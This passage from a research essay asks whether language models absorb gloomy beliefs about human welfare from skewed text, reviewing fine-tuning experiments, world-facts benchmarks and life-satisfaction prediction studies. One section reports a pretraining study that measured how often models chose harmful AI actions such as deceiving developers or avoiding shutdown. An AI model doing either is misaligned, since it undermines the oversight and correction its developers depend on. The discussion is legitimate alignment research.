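Most writers never say how well they think people's lives are going, but their view may show in passing remarks, and a model could learn it from those. The experiment by Wu and colleagues, which used reactions to small events such as a late bus, is good evidence that a model can learn beliefs about the self this way.

The team used ten openly available, already post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 343 short replies for nearly every one of the six beliefs. The team then trained a small add-on to each model's weights on each set of replies. Words that named the belief, such as "worthless", appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

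Each questionnaire item offered six answers, one for each belief, so a model with no leaning would choose a given belief about 17% of the time. After training, the models chose the trained belief on 31% to 41% of the items about matters the training replies had not covered, such as coping, memory and the causes of events. The increase ranged from 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points, depending on the model, and was broadly similar to the increase on items that resembled the training replies.

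Some of this was a general shift in tone, since training on a negative belief also made other negative answers more common. But the trained belief made up 46% to 52% of the answers that shared its positive or negative tone, compared with the 33% expected from an even spread. The exception was training on "unlovable", which increased choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable". The beliefs also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained to believe they were incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained to believe they were capable.

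Web text differs from this training material in ways that should weaken the effect. The increase in one Llama model fell from 22.0 points to 16.5 when the team presented the same sentences as another person's thoughts, and to 11.2 when the team presented them as examples on a therapy worksheet. To a model, most web text is also other people's words. Replacing some of the replies with replies that expressed a different belief also weakened the effect, and the web mixes the views of millions of people.

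On the other hand, the models' judgements about other people changed about as much as their judgements about themselves, even for a character who never appeared in training. This makes it more plausible that some people's gloomy remarks could affect a model's view of people in general. *Social Priors* (2026) likewise reports that training on descriptions of AI users shifts a model's broader beliefs about how good and safe the world is. But Wu and colleagues did not ask how well people's lives are going, so their results don't show that a model would underestimate life satisfaction in Tajikistan.

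### From a few hundred replies to the whole web

The late-bus experiment used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of text. Fine-tuning is a good way to show cause and effect because researchers can give copies of one model different text and keep everything else the same. They can use it to show that a belief can spread from the training text to questions the text never covered.

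Fine-tuning is a poor way to find out how large the effect is in pretraining. The 343 replies all expressed one belief, they came at the very end of training, and the model could train on them up to eight times. During pretraining, the same replies would be scattered among billions of other passages, many of which contradict them. Their effect might then be negligible, or a slight bias across a vast amount of text might add up to a strong belief. Fine-tuning also starts with a model that can already imitate gloomy people, so it may only bring out one of the characters the model learned in pretraining.

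*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how pretraining text affects a model's behavior. The team trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, varying how the training text described AI systems. Each version used roughly 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, which helps explain why such experiments are rare. The team then gave each version scenarios with two possible actions for an AI assistant, one of them harmful, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

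| Training text | Harmful choices, scenarios related to the added text | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The removed text included ordinary discussion of AI as well as stories of evil machines. Removing it made the model choose harmful actions less often, which is evidence that the existing web text had influenced it. Adding more bad examples had a small effect that did not extend to other scenarios, perhaps because the web already contains so many. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which extended to other scenarios.

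The scenarios measure how a model predicts an AI assistant will act, and the model may treat such text as a description of itself. It has no similar reason to treat text about villagers in Niger that way. The added text also presented each scenario in thousands of versions, and most facts about human welfare are repeated far less often. Still, the results make it harder to argue that text has such an effect only during fine-tuning.

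They also bear on whether later training corrects a skew. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read extra good examples. The influence of the good examples therefore lasted, but the model that had read extra bad examples ended up making fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that plentiful early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

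In the medical study, Chen and colleagues found that none of the post-training methods they examined in versions of Llama 2, a Meta model, moved its disease rankings closer to the official figures. This is unsurprising if nobody rewarded the model for matching those figures. Tice's post-training did include examples of safe behaviour, although mostly about other dangers.

### When skewed text should produce skewed beliefs

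These experiments suggest that the risk is greatest when people rarely state a fact outright, most of the relevant text is skewed in the same direction, and nobody corrects the model afterwards. Life satisfaction in a poor country with little local writing online is a good example. The risk should be lower for the worldwide poverty rate, because many pages give the figure.

To test this directly, researchers could invent several countries in which 70% of people live well, and train copies of a model on stories about them with *r* set to 1, 3 or 6. A model that copied the frequencies in the text would estimate that 70%, 44% and 28% of people live well, respectively. A model that corrected fully for reporting bias would answer 70% each time, but it would need a way to learn the true share, such as survey results in a few of the stories. Researchers could vary the number of survey results to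 find how many the model needs to correct for the bias.

Existing models allow weaker tests. If skewed text causes gloomy welfare beliefs, several things should follow:

| What to compare | Expected result | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with similar news coverage but more or fewer published survey results | Larger downward errors where survey results are scarce | Errors of the same size in both groups |
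| A base model and the assistant built from it | Downward errors already present in the base model | Downward errors only in the assistant |
| The same question in the style of a news story and of a survey report | Lower estimates in the news style | No difference between the styles |
| Trends in places where coverage of bad lives has and has not increased | More missed improvements where it has increased | Equally many in both places |

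None of these comparisons would be conclusive alone. Countries with few surveys also tend to be poor, for instance, so a model whose estimates tracked national income could produce the first pattern without any influence from bad news. Researchers would have to compare countries with similar incomes.

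## Language models answering fact questions about global development

The simplest way to check existing models for gloomy beliefs is to give them the kind of quiz on world facts that people fail, as Gapminder did with its Artificial Worldview Benchmark. The chatbots did far better than the public, but their scores don't show whether their mistakes make the world look worse or better than it is.

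### How Gapminder tests chatbots

Gapminder took the benchmark's 365 questions from a collection of more than 1,500 that it uses to teach the public. Each question has a correct option, a wrong one and a very wrong one. For example, on the question about North America's share of the world's waste, 14% is correct and 42% is very wrong.

The designers, Guohua Zheng, Fredrik Wollsén and Ola Rosling, produced the 108 wordings with templates that put each question in a different setting. One template asks for text for a museum poster that will attract visitors. Another asks for the most correct option and a three-step description of how the chatbot reached it. A model that receives all 365 questions in every template answers 39,420 prompts.

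Chatbots normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Gapminder set it to 0.01, which removes nearly all the randomness, so differences between a model's answers should come mainly from the wording of the prompts. The team added no standing instructions and left each model's defaults in place.

The three models that mark the answers are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A mark stands if at least two of them agree on it. If all three disagree, the answer counts as indecisive, along with error messages, equivocal replies and replies that miss the question. The score is

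correct rate = correct answers / (all answers − indecisive answers) × 100%

Suppose a model answers the 108 versions of a question with 60 correct answers, 30 wrong or very wrong ones, and 18 indecisive ones. Its correct rate excludes the indecisive answers, so it is 60/90, or 67%, although only 56% of all its answers were correct. A model can therefore raise its score by giving indecisive answers where it would otherwise be wrong.

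Leaving out non-answers can even change which model comes first. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* describes a set of factual tests from Google DeepMind. On questions that models had to answer from memory, GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the time and OpenAI's older o3 only 1.9%, The Decoder reports. Among the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%. Multiplying by the share attempted reverses the order:

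- GPT-5: 0.867 × 64.3% ≈ 55.7% of all questions
- o3: 0.981 × 58.2% ≈ 57.1% of all questions

The true score depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer, so neither figure can be called the true one. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, subtracts marks for wrong answers and rewards models for abstaining when unsure. Only three of the models in the original test scored above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones.

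### How the chatbots scored

WAB's *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a school's guide for teachers, reports that chatbots far outperformed people in one round of Gapminder's test at the start of 2025 but still had some misconceptions. *Analysis of Different LLMs (Large Language Models)*, a student's course project, used Gapminder's data to compare models from several companies. All of them appeared to be right at least half the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The public got only 18% right on Gapminder's 2017 quiz, though that quiz had just 12 questions.

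The best model in the student's comparison was o3. Newer models did not always beat older ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, at least one template, which mentions Wikipedia, seems not to have been used with every model. Some templates produce more correct answers than others, so this could partly explain the differences between models. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them, so the scores show how chatbots performed then.

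The results make it unlikely that these chatbots shared the public's general picture of the world, since a model with all the same misconceptions would also have scored below chance. But a model can have a group of strong misconceptions and still score above chance on average. For example, a model that answers 60% of 325 questions correctly and 10% of the other 40 still averages about 55%.

The 108 versions help to separate a false belief from a guess. If a model picks the same wrong option in nearly every version, it probably has a stable misconception. If its answer depends on the version, it may have no settled answer. On the waste question, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose 42% when asked for a museum poster but correctly chose 14% when asked to explain its answer in steps.

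The request for an attractive poster may have led the model to choose the most dramatic number. If so, the same model could give a sober answer to a student and an alarming one to a journalist or fundraiser. One example can't establish a general pattern, though the student's analysis also found that accuracy varied between templates. A researcher could test this explanation by comparing templates that ask for something eye-catching with plain ones and checking whether the extra errors are mostly pessimistic.

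### Counting gloomy and rosy errors

To summarise directional errors in one number, let *G* be the number of errors that make the world look worse than it is, and *R* the number that make it look better. A directional index is then

*D* = (*G* − *R*) / (*G* + *R*)

The index runs from −1, when every error is rosy, to 1, when every error is gloomy. A model with 14 gloomy errors and 6 rosy ones has an index of (14 − 6) / 20 = 0.4.

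The choice of answer options can produce an index of 0.4 even if a model is not pessimistic. When the correct option is the most positive of the three, any wrong answer is too negative, even one chosen at random.

| Correct option | Wrong options | Index of a random guesser |
|---|---|---|
| The rosiest | Both gloomy | 1 |
| The middle one | One gloomy, one rosy | 0 |
| The gloomiest | Both rosy | −1 |

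Suppose that 10 of the model's 20 errors were on questions where the correct option was the rosiest, and 10 on questions where it was in the middle. A random guesser who missed the same 20 questions would have an expected index of

(10 × 1 + 10 × 0) / 20 = 0.5

The model's 0.4 is slightly lower than that. Ten of its 14 gloomy errors were on questions where every wrong answer was gloomy. On the other ten questions it got wrong, both kinds of error were possible, and it leaned slightly towards optimism, with 4 gloomy errors and 6 rosy ones.

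This problem is serious for Gapminder's questions, because the correct option was the most optimistic one in eight of the 12 questions on its 2017 quiz. If the 365 questions have a similar balance, almost any model would have a high index. As with surveys of the public, the best evidence would come from questions whose correct option falls between a more optimistic and a more pessimistic one.

Questions whose correct answer is the most optimistic or the most pessimistic option can still provide evidence if there are enough of each kind. A pessimistic model should miss more questions when the most optimistic option is correct than when the most pessimistic one is. The two groups would have to be equally hard in other ways, which is difficult to arrange when Gapminder chooses questions because people get them wrong. For example, a model might miss a question about vaccination more often than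 one about plastic just because fewer pages discuss vaccination.

A small number of errors can also look like bias by chance. If gloomy and rosy errors were equally likely, 20 errors would split 14 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 12% of the time. Asking each question 108 times helps little, because a single misconception can produce 108 errors, so the number of different questions a model gets wrong matters much more.

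On some questions, it is unclear whether a wrong answer is gloomy. Overestimating North America's share of waste makes North Americans look more wasteful but everyone else less wasteful, so counting that error as gloomy would be arbitrary. Researchers should decide which options are gloomy before they see the models' answers, and leave out questions on which reasonable people would disagree.

Gapminder publishes its data for anyone to use, so a researcher could label the wrong options and calculate the index. It is not yet known whether chatbots' errors on these questions tend to be pessimistic.

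Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026), an article on an American opinion site, describes a newer test that instead sorts errors by political direction. The research group Just Facts gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude 100 multiple-choice questions designed to draw out falsehoods from the left and from the right. One question was what share of American households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. All four chatbots chose the correct answer, less than 1%. The other options were about 5% and about 10%.

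Any wrong answer to that question would have been too pessimistic, so the answers are weak evidence against pessimism on a subject where pessimistic claims are common. But this is only one question, and its answer depends heavily on the words "hunger" and "on an average day". The share of families who worry about affording food at some point in a year is much larger. Political direction is also a poor measure of pessimism, since the left and the right can each exaggerate different bad news.

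### Estimating figures for individual countries

Another way to test models is to ask for a number. In Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, 20 models released in 2023 had to give 11 World Bank statistics for about 200 countries, including maternal mortality, unemployment and access to electricity. That made 2,225 questions per model. If *a* is the model's figure and *b* is the World Bank's, the error is

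|*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*)

All 20 models did worse on some regions than others. The average error was about 0.32 (for example, answering 68 when the correct answer is 100) for North America and for Europe and Central Asia, and about one and a half times as large for Sub-Saharan Africa.

It could equally mean answering 100 when the truth is 68, because the vertical bars in the formula remove the sign. Dropping the bars and multiplying by 1 for statistics where higher is better, and by −1 where lower is better, would show the direction of the error. Suppose 80% of a country's people have electricity and a model answers 60%. The signed error is (60 − 80)/80 = −0.25. If the country has 300 maternal deaths per 100,000 births and the model answers 400, the signed error is −1 × (400 − 300)/400, also −0.25. Both answers make the country look worse than it is. Population and farmland have no better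 or worse direction, so a test for negativity bias would leave them out.

Loaiza and colleagues recorded whether the models' press-freedom ratings were too high or too low, and found that they were too low for most countries. Moayeri and colleagues found that models make larger errors about poorer regions. Such errors are bad for people there whether the estimates are too high or too low, but their size alone does not support the claim that models underestimate well-being.

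Rankings are even less informative about general pessimism. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) had models rate places around the world from 0.0 to 9.9 on subjects such as infant mortality and population density. The best models' ratings of infant mortality had a rank correlation of up to 0.85 with the real figures, so they put places in roughly the right order.

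A model that estimated infant mortality at twice the true figure everywhere would still rank every place correctly. Errors in rank also have to balance, since one place can move up only if others move down. Manvi and colleagues could therefore use rankings to map which places models rated too high or too low relative to others, but not to show that a model's estimates were too pessimistic for the world as a whole.

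Models gave lower ratings to places with worse living conditions, even on subjects such as people's morality and intelligence, with correlations of up to 0.70 between ratings and infant survival. A model that has never learned a particular statistic for a poor district could rely on a similar association with poverty. It might then estimate access to electricity well but misjudge how often neighbours help each other.

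More recent models still have large gaps of this kind. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 100 questions about population and health in Nigeria, such as the fertility rate, and the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. Native speakers of four Nigerian languages wrote the questions, and the correct answers came from official statistics. The models had to supply an answer instead of choosing one from a list.

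In English, the three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, got 28% or 29% of the Nigerian answers right. The same models scored between 66% and 79% on the British and American versions. Asking the questions in Yorùbá lowered the eight models' average score on Nigeria by 9 points. Letting them answer the Yorùbá questions in English made almost no difference, so the low scores were mostly due to missing factual knowledge.

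The team then tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries, with 6,689 questions in English:

| Subject | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Culture | 95.8% |
| Politics | 97.7% |
| Statistics | 26.0% |

A model can therefore name a country's capital and president but fail to give the correct child mortality rate. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that this is because most training text is ordinary prose, whereas official statistics are often in tables inside long PDF reports. If so, skewed text could easily distort models' answers about African statistics, because few pages state the facts outright.

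Answers outside the 26% marked correct may still have been close, because the marking allowed for rounding but not for near misses. If the official figure were 65%, an answer of 61% would count as wrong, as would 20%. On a Gapminder question with options of 20%, 40% and 60%, a model relying on the 61% figure would still choose correctly. A model can therefore do well on Gapminder's widely spaced options even if it gets few exact figures right.

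The Nigerian results also rest on few independent facts, since 81 of the 100 questions came from one survey report. Claude Opus 5 marked all the answers, including its own, and Afolabi and colleagues have not yet compared its marks with human marks. Neither problem is likely to explain the large gap between 28% and the scores on Britain and America. But the scores count only right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether the model's guesses about African lives are too bleak.

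### Models that answer "no" when they don't know

Yes–no questions create a different problem, because some models answer "no" too often. Researchers call this "negative bias", but it has nothing to do with a gloomy view of the world. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, studied it by asking the same questions in two formats. One asked the model to say yes or no, and the other asked it to choose between two statements with the same meaning. For each format they calculated

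Δ = accuracy when the right answer is "no" − accuracy when the right answer is "yes"

and then combined the two:

negative bias score = ½ × (Δ for yes–no questions − Δ for choices between statements)

For example, suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the yes–no questions whose answer is "no" and 60% of those whose answer is "yes", so its Δ is 0.20. If it gets 72% and 68% right when choosing between statements, its Δ there is 0.04, and its negative bias score is 0.08. Both formats test the same facts, so the score reflects a preference for the word "no".

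Song and colleagues tested four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on seven sets of questions. They sorted the questions into those each model could answer correctly, those it would answer wrongly, and those it knew too little to answer. The preference for "no" was strongest in the last group, where the score for this bias was positive in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and question set. Larger models were not clearly less biased. It is uncertain whether the newest models behave the same way.

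A preference for answering "no" could easily pass for pessimism. A model might answer "no" 70% of the time regardless of the question. If a researcher asks it whether each of 100 trends has improved, and all of them have, it gets only 30 right and looks very pessimistic. If the researcher instead asks whether each trend has got worse, it gets 70 right and looks well informed. A fair test would ask both questions about each trend and average the scores, which here would give 50%, the same as chance.

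Letting a model answer "I don't know" usually reduced the bias, but it can also change which errors remain. When GPT-4o lacked the knowledge to answer a yes–no question, this option removed about 62% of its wrong "no" answers but only 44% of its wrong "yes" answers. If the questions asked whether things had improved, most of the errors removed would have been pessimistic. A model could therefore look less pessimistic on a test that excludes non-answers than on one that requires a yes or no.

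Supplying relevant information also reduced the bias. Asking models to reason step by step usually increased it, although people often use that technique to improve answers. Gapminder's questions avoid most of these difficulties by offering three substantive options instead of "yes" and "no". However, models sometimes choose a multiple-choice option because of its letter or position. When testing models' knowledge, Song and colleagues shuffled the options of their yes–no questions three times and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way each time.

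### Old figures, memorised answers and web search

A model can also seem negatively biased because it learned from old text. Child deaths have fallen a lot since 1990, so an old figure makes the world look worse than it is. The error runs the other way for problems that have become more common, such as worry.

Changes in definition can have a similar effect. The World Bank raised its extreme poverty line in June 2025, so a model that accurately gives the number of people below the old line would now seem too optimistic. A good test would therefore state the year and the poverty line in the question.

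Moayeri and colleagues checked whether models' knowledge was out of date by comparing their answers with World Bank figures from different years. Some models from 2023 were already slightly out of date. The same comparison could help distinguish pessimism from outdated knowledge if it recorded whether each answer was too high or too low. If a model's figures for child deaths, schooling and electricity all match those of 2015, old data would be a better explanation than general pessimism. Old data can't explain figures that are worse than those for any recent year.

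Models' errors on Nigerian statistics do not seem to come mainly from the age of the data. Models did about equally badly on questions about the 2006 census (9.2% correct) and a 2024 health survey (8.6%). Only three questions were about the census, so the comparison is weak.

The opposite risk is that models have memorised the answers and so look better informed than they are. Gapminder shares its questions freely for use in teaching, and the most famous ones appear in *Factfulness*. A model's training data may well include the question about extreme poverty next to its answer, that the share of people living in it almost halved. The 108 templates do not rule this out, because they change the setting but keep the same fact and three options.

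Memorising a correct answer is one way of knowing it, so a model's score on a memorised question is accurate, but it does not show that the model knows as much about facts that do not appear in well-known quizzes. Researchers could check this by asking about related facts. If a model correctly answers Gapminder's question about girls' schooling in low-income countries, they could also ask it roughly how many girls finish primary school in Rwanda, or how that figure has changed since 2000. If it does much worse on these questions, its quiz score overstates how well it knows the subject.

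Keeping some questions private is another protection. Google DeepMind uses both public and private questions in FACTS to make the test harder to game, according to The Decoder. Private questions can do little to teach the public, so Gapminder would need a separate set for testing chatbots.

A chatbot's answers with web search on are a poor guide to the beliefs it acquired in training. GPT-5 scored 77.7% on the part of FACTS that involves searching and 55.8% on the part that relies on memory. The two parts test different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much searching helps.

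A model can cite a source without having looked anything up. Moayeri and colleagues found models that cited the World Bank for figures it had never published. Researchers should turn search off to measure how training has affected a model's answers. If they are studying what users are told about the world, they should test the product with the settings those users have, since it may search for some questions and answer others from training alone.

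## Language models estimating life satisfaction

Life satisfaction can only be measured by asking people, unlike electricity access or schooling, which official statistics can measure. In the largest test of whether language models can predict people's answers, four models guessed how 64,000 people in 64 countries had rated their lives. The guesses were too low for some groups and too high for others, and the models had no shared tendency to guess too low.

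### Guessing a stranger's answer

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) randomly picked 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries in the 2017–2022 World Values Survey. They turned each person's answers to 46 questions into a written profile covering age, schooling, work, income, health, religion, trust in institutions, how much freedom the person felt they had, and whether they had gone without food or medicine. Each profile also gave the person's country and ended with the question "Overall, how satisfied is this person with their life nowadays?" The model had to reply with one number from 0 to 10.

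The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. None of them was given any respondent's satisfaction score, so they had to estimate it from the person's profile and whatever they had learned in training about what makes people satisfied.

For comparison, the team used two kinds of regression, both of which multiply each item in the profile by a weight and add up the results. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that fit the data best, and lasso regression also drops items that contribute little. The team fitted both to 80% of the respondents, about 51,200 people, and tested them on the rest. Both are demanding benchmarks because they were fitted to that many real satisfaction scores from the same survey.

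### How large the errors were

The main measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the guess and the person's own answer:

mean absolute error = sum of |guess − answer| / number of people

Suppose three people answer 3, 7 and 9, and a model predicts 6, 7 and 8. It misses by 3, 0 and 1, so its mean absolute error is 4/3, or about 1.33.

Both regressions had an error of 1.37. GPT and Llama did best among the language models, with 1.57, and Gemma did worst, with 1.80. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere* (2025), the earlier preprint, reports the same figures. Its opening presents language models as a promising, low-cost way to measure well-being, whereas in the published article the team concludes that they are not a valid or ethical substitute for asking people.

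One way to judge these errors is to compare them with the error from guessing the same number for everyone. The survey answers average about 7, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.28. If they followed a bell curve, guessing 7 for everyone would give a mean absolute error of about 1.8. This figure is rough because the real answers are not bell-shaped, but it suggests that Gemma's guesses were about as far off as guessing 7 for everyone. GPT and Llama improved on that single guess by a little over half as much as the regressions did.

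The task is hard even for regressions fitted to the survey. They miss by well over a point because the questionnaire leaves out many things that matter to people, such as a recent divorce or death in the family.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues compare the gap of 0.43 points between Gemma and the regressions with the effect of losing a job or getting married. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but unemployment moves people's satisfaction in one direction, whereas a mean absolute error combines guesses that are too high with guesses that are too low. Like the errors on World Bank statistics, it doesn't show whether the guesses are too low on average, which a test for pessimism would need to measure.

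### Whether the guesses were too low on average

The preprint's appendix gives each model's average guess. The fourth column below shows the average signed error, which is the model's average minus the survey average, so a negative number means the model guessed too low.

| | Average | Standard deviation | Difference from survey | Difference after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 7.01 | 2.28 | | |
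| GPT-4o mini | 6.93 | 1.27 | −0.08 | +0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.34 | 1.36 | +0.33 | +0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.95 | 1.07 | −0.06 | +0.28 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.00 | 1.19 | −1.00 | −0.67 |

On average, estimates from GPT and Llama were almost exactly right, Claude's were too high, and Gemma's were a full point too low. Gemma's low estimates probably explain much of its large mean absolute error.

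The last column allows for a flaw in the prompt. The World Values Survey uses a scale from 1 to 10, but the team asked the models for a number from 0 to 10 and kept that wording in the published version. To put a survey answer *x* on the models' scale, one can use

rescaled answer = (*x* − 1) × 10/9

This turns the survey average of 7.01 into 6.68. Compared with that figure, three of the four models guessed too high.

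It isn't clear which comparison is fairer. None of the models guessed 0, so they may have been using the scale much as if it started at 1. People also don't adjust their answers this neatly when a scale changes, and many would probably say 7 on either scale. But in both comparisons Claude's guesses are too high and Gemma's are too low, so neither supports the claim that language models in general underestimate how satisfied people are.

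### Compression towards the middle

Large errors cancel out in the averages. All the methods, including the regressions, made their largest errors for people at the ends of the scale, especially those who rated their satisfaction at 4 or lower. Their smallest errors were for people who answered between 6 and 8. The language models showed this pattern most strongly. A large error for someone who answered 1 or 2 almost has to be an overestimate, because there is little room to guess lower. The models therefore overestimated the life satisfaction of the least satisfied people.

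A pessimistic model would produce a different pattern. In the hypothetical example below, the pessimistic model guesses one point too low for everyone, while the other model moves every answer halfway towards 7.

| Person's own answer | Pessimistic model | Compressing model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 |

The compressing model follows the rule

guess = *m* + *k* × (answer − *m*)

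where *m* is the middle it moves towards, here 7, and *k* is the share of the real difference that it keeps, here one half. It overestimates everyone below 7 and underestimates everyone above it. The standard deviations in the appendix fit this description, since the models' guesses are only about half as spread out as people's real answers.

Some compression of the estimates is sensible. If we know only that a man is healthy, married and employed, the best guess might be 7 or 8, even though some men like him would answer 3. A forecaster who tries to keep errors small will make guesses that vary less than the true answers, which is why the regressions also erred most at the ends of the scale.

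Compression is harder to excuse for whole countries, because surveys publish national averages that a model could learn. Pataranutaporn and colleagues calculated a country effect, which is how much more or less satisfied people in a country are than Americans with similar incomes, health, jobs and so on. These effects ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 in the survey but were mostly between −0.5 and +0.5 in the models' guesses, and Llama's stayed within about 0.2 of zero.

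The direction of the error depended on the region. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru are considerably more satisfied than comparable Americans, but the models gave these countries effects near zero or negative. The models overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Iraq, which had the lowest effects in the survey but were only slightly below average in the models' guesses. Claude guessed that people in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya were at least as satisfied as comparable Americans, and its guesses moved closer to the survey when the team told it that satisfaction tends to be lower in the region.

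Country effects alone can't reveal a model that is equally pessimistic everywhere. If a model lowered its guesses by the same amount for every country, its country effects would still range from −2.1 to +1.0, because they are measured relative to the United States. The models' much narrower range is evidence of compression, but one needs the averages in the appendix to rule out a general downward shift for three of the models.

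Gemma seems to have had both problems. After adjusting for people's characteristics, its errors were smallest in Iraq and largest in Mexico, whereas those of GPT and Llama were smallest in the Netherlands and largest in Ethiopia. A model whose estimates are low everywhere will have smaller errors in unhappy countries than in happy ones.

These results are a problem for the theory that bad news lowers models' estimates of life satisfaction. English-language coverage of Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Iraq has featured war, hunger and economic collapse, so the theory predicts low estimates for those countries, but the estimates were too high. The low estimates for Latin America fit the theory better, since the region's crime and political crises get a lot of coverage. But compression of the estimates toward the average explains these errors as well as the overestimates.

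However, the profiles may have reduced the influence of news. A model told that a woman in Addis Ababa is healthy, employed and in the middle of the income scale may rely less on its general picture of Ethiopia. Asking for the country's average satisfaction without giving a profile would test that general picture more directly.

The income question could also have made the guesses for poor countries too high. The survey records income as one of ten steps within the respondent's own country, and the fifth step in Ethiopia represents far less money than the fifth step in the United States. A model that treated the two alike would overestimate how comfortable the Ethiopian was. Consistent with this, all four models predicted nearly the same increase in satisfaction per income step in less developed and richer countries, although the actual increase is larger in less developed ones.

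### Why errors were larger in poor countries

The part of the models' errors that people's characteristics could explain was larger in countries with lower incomes, less internet access and more inequality. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to training text that comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries. That is plausible, but they did not examine any training text. The pattern could instead arise because the models made their largest errors about dissatisfied people, who are more common in poor countries. Comparing the language models with the regressions country by country would help distinguish these explanations, because a shortage of text about Ethiopia, for example, would affect only the language models.

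The published article also gives evidence that three of the models were less accurate in less developed countries, but its wording is confusing. It says that country effects became "increasingly negative" there, which could be mistaken for evidence that the models' guesses were lower. According to its caption, the accompanying graph plots effects on the size of the errors, and the preprint describes the same result as larger errors.

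### Which causes of satisfaction the models overrate

To find out what the models relied on, the team fitted the same regression to people's real answers and to each of the four models' guesses. Comparing the weights shows how much each item mattered to people's answers and to each model's guesses.

| Item in the profile | In people's answers | In the models' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Lowers satisfaction | Lowers it too much |
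| Poor health | Lowers satisfaction | Lowers it too much |
| Education | Little effect once income and other factors are taken into account | Raises it clearly |
| Belief that democracy is important | Smaller effect | Larger effect |
| Income | Rises steeply from the second step to the tenth | Rises too gently |
| Feeling free to choose how to live | Strongly raises satisfaction | Raises it too little |

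In the preprint the team noted that Claude was an exception on education, a detail missing from the published discussion.

Whether a model underestimates a person's life satisfaction therefore depends on the kind of hardship. The models would tend to underestimate the satisfaction of a woman who has just lost her job but has a good income from renting out a flat and feels in control of her life. They would tend to overestimate it for a woman in the same country who has a secure job but earns very little and whose husband's family makes her decisions.

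Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the models' estimates follow what people write about. Western writers dwell on the misery of unemployment, and people in public debate treat education as a mark of success. This resembles reporting bias. The models' exaggeration of the harm of unemployment and illness is the closest the study comes to showing a model learning from overly negative text. But the same explanation applies to education, whose benefits the models overestimated. For the same reason, models would give too little weight to hardships that people discuss less often, such as having little say over one's own life.

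### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

The team tested part of this explanation by inventing four pairs of characteristics that nobody could have written about before and that had no real connection to life satisfaction. In one pair, a person either listened to unicorn voices every day or had a dinosaur companion. OpenAI's o3 model wrote fake research papers reporting that one characteristic in each pair raised satisfaction and the other lowered it. Each effect was 0.3 standard deviations, or about 0.7 points given the spread of the survey answers.

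The team included these papers in the models' prompt. They then took profiles from the survey, added one odd characteristic to each, and asked for a satisfaction score as before. They used the two characteristics in the papers and five that the papers never mentioned, whose wording moved gradually from one of the paper characteristics to the other. For instance, hearing messages from mythical beings was close to the unicorn voices, and keeping an ancient dragon as a pet was close to the dinosaur.

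Pataranutaporn and colleagues reasoned that a model that applied only what the papers reported would change its guesses only for the two original characteristics. GPT and Gemma instead changed their guesses smoothly along the whole series, and Llama did so less strongly. Claude's guesses moved in the same direction, but too little to distinguish from those of a version given no papers. When the papers reversed the two effects, the slope also reversed, and papers about unrelated inventions produced no slope.

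This is good evidence that some models extend a claim about one thing to others described in similar words. The team says these models rely on linguistic association rather than conceptual understanding, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Someone who believed that dinosaur companions make people miserable could reasonably expect a pet dragon to do the same. Separating the two explanations would require statements with similar wording but different meanings, such as having a dinosaur companion and having a dinosaur poster.

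The experiment also used papers in the prompt, so it doesn't show how the models came to overrate education during training. The experiment's size is unclear because the article gives 2,800 prompts per model in the results and 8,400 in the methods.

Another limit of the whole study is the age and size of its models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were cheap, fast versions even when they came out in 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced them. The study also compares people at only one point in time, so it can't show whether the models' estimates reflect the rise in satisfaction in Serbia or the fall among young Americans.

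### Predicting what people believe about each other

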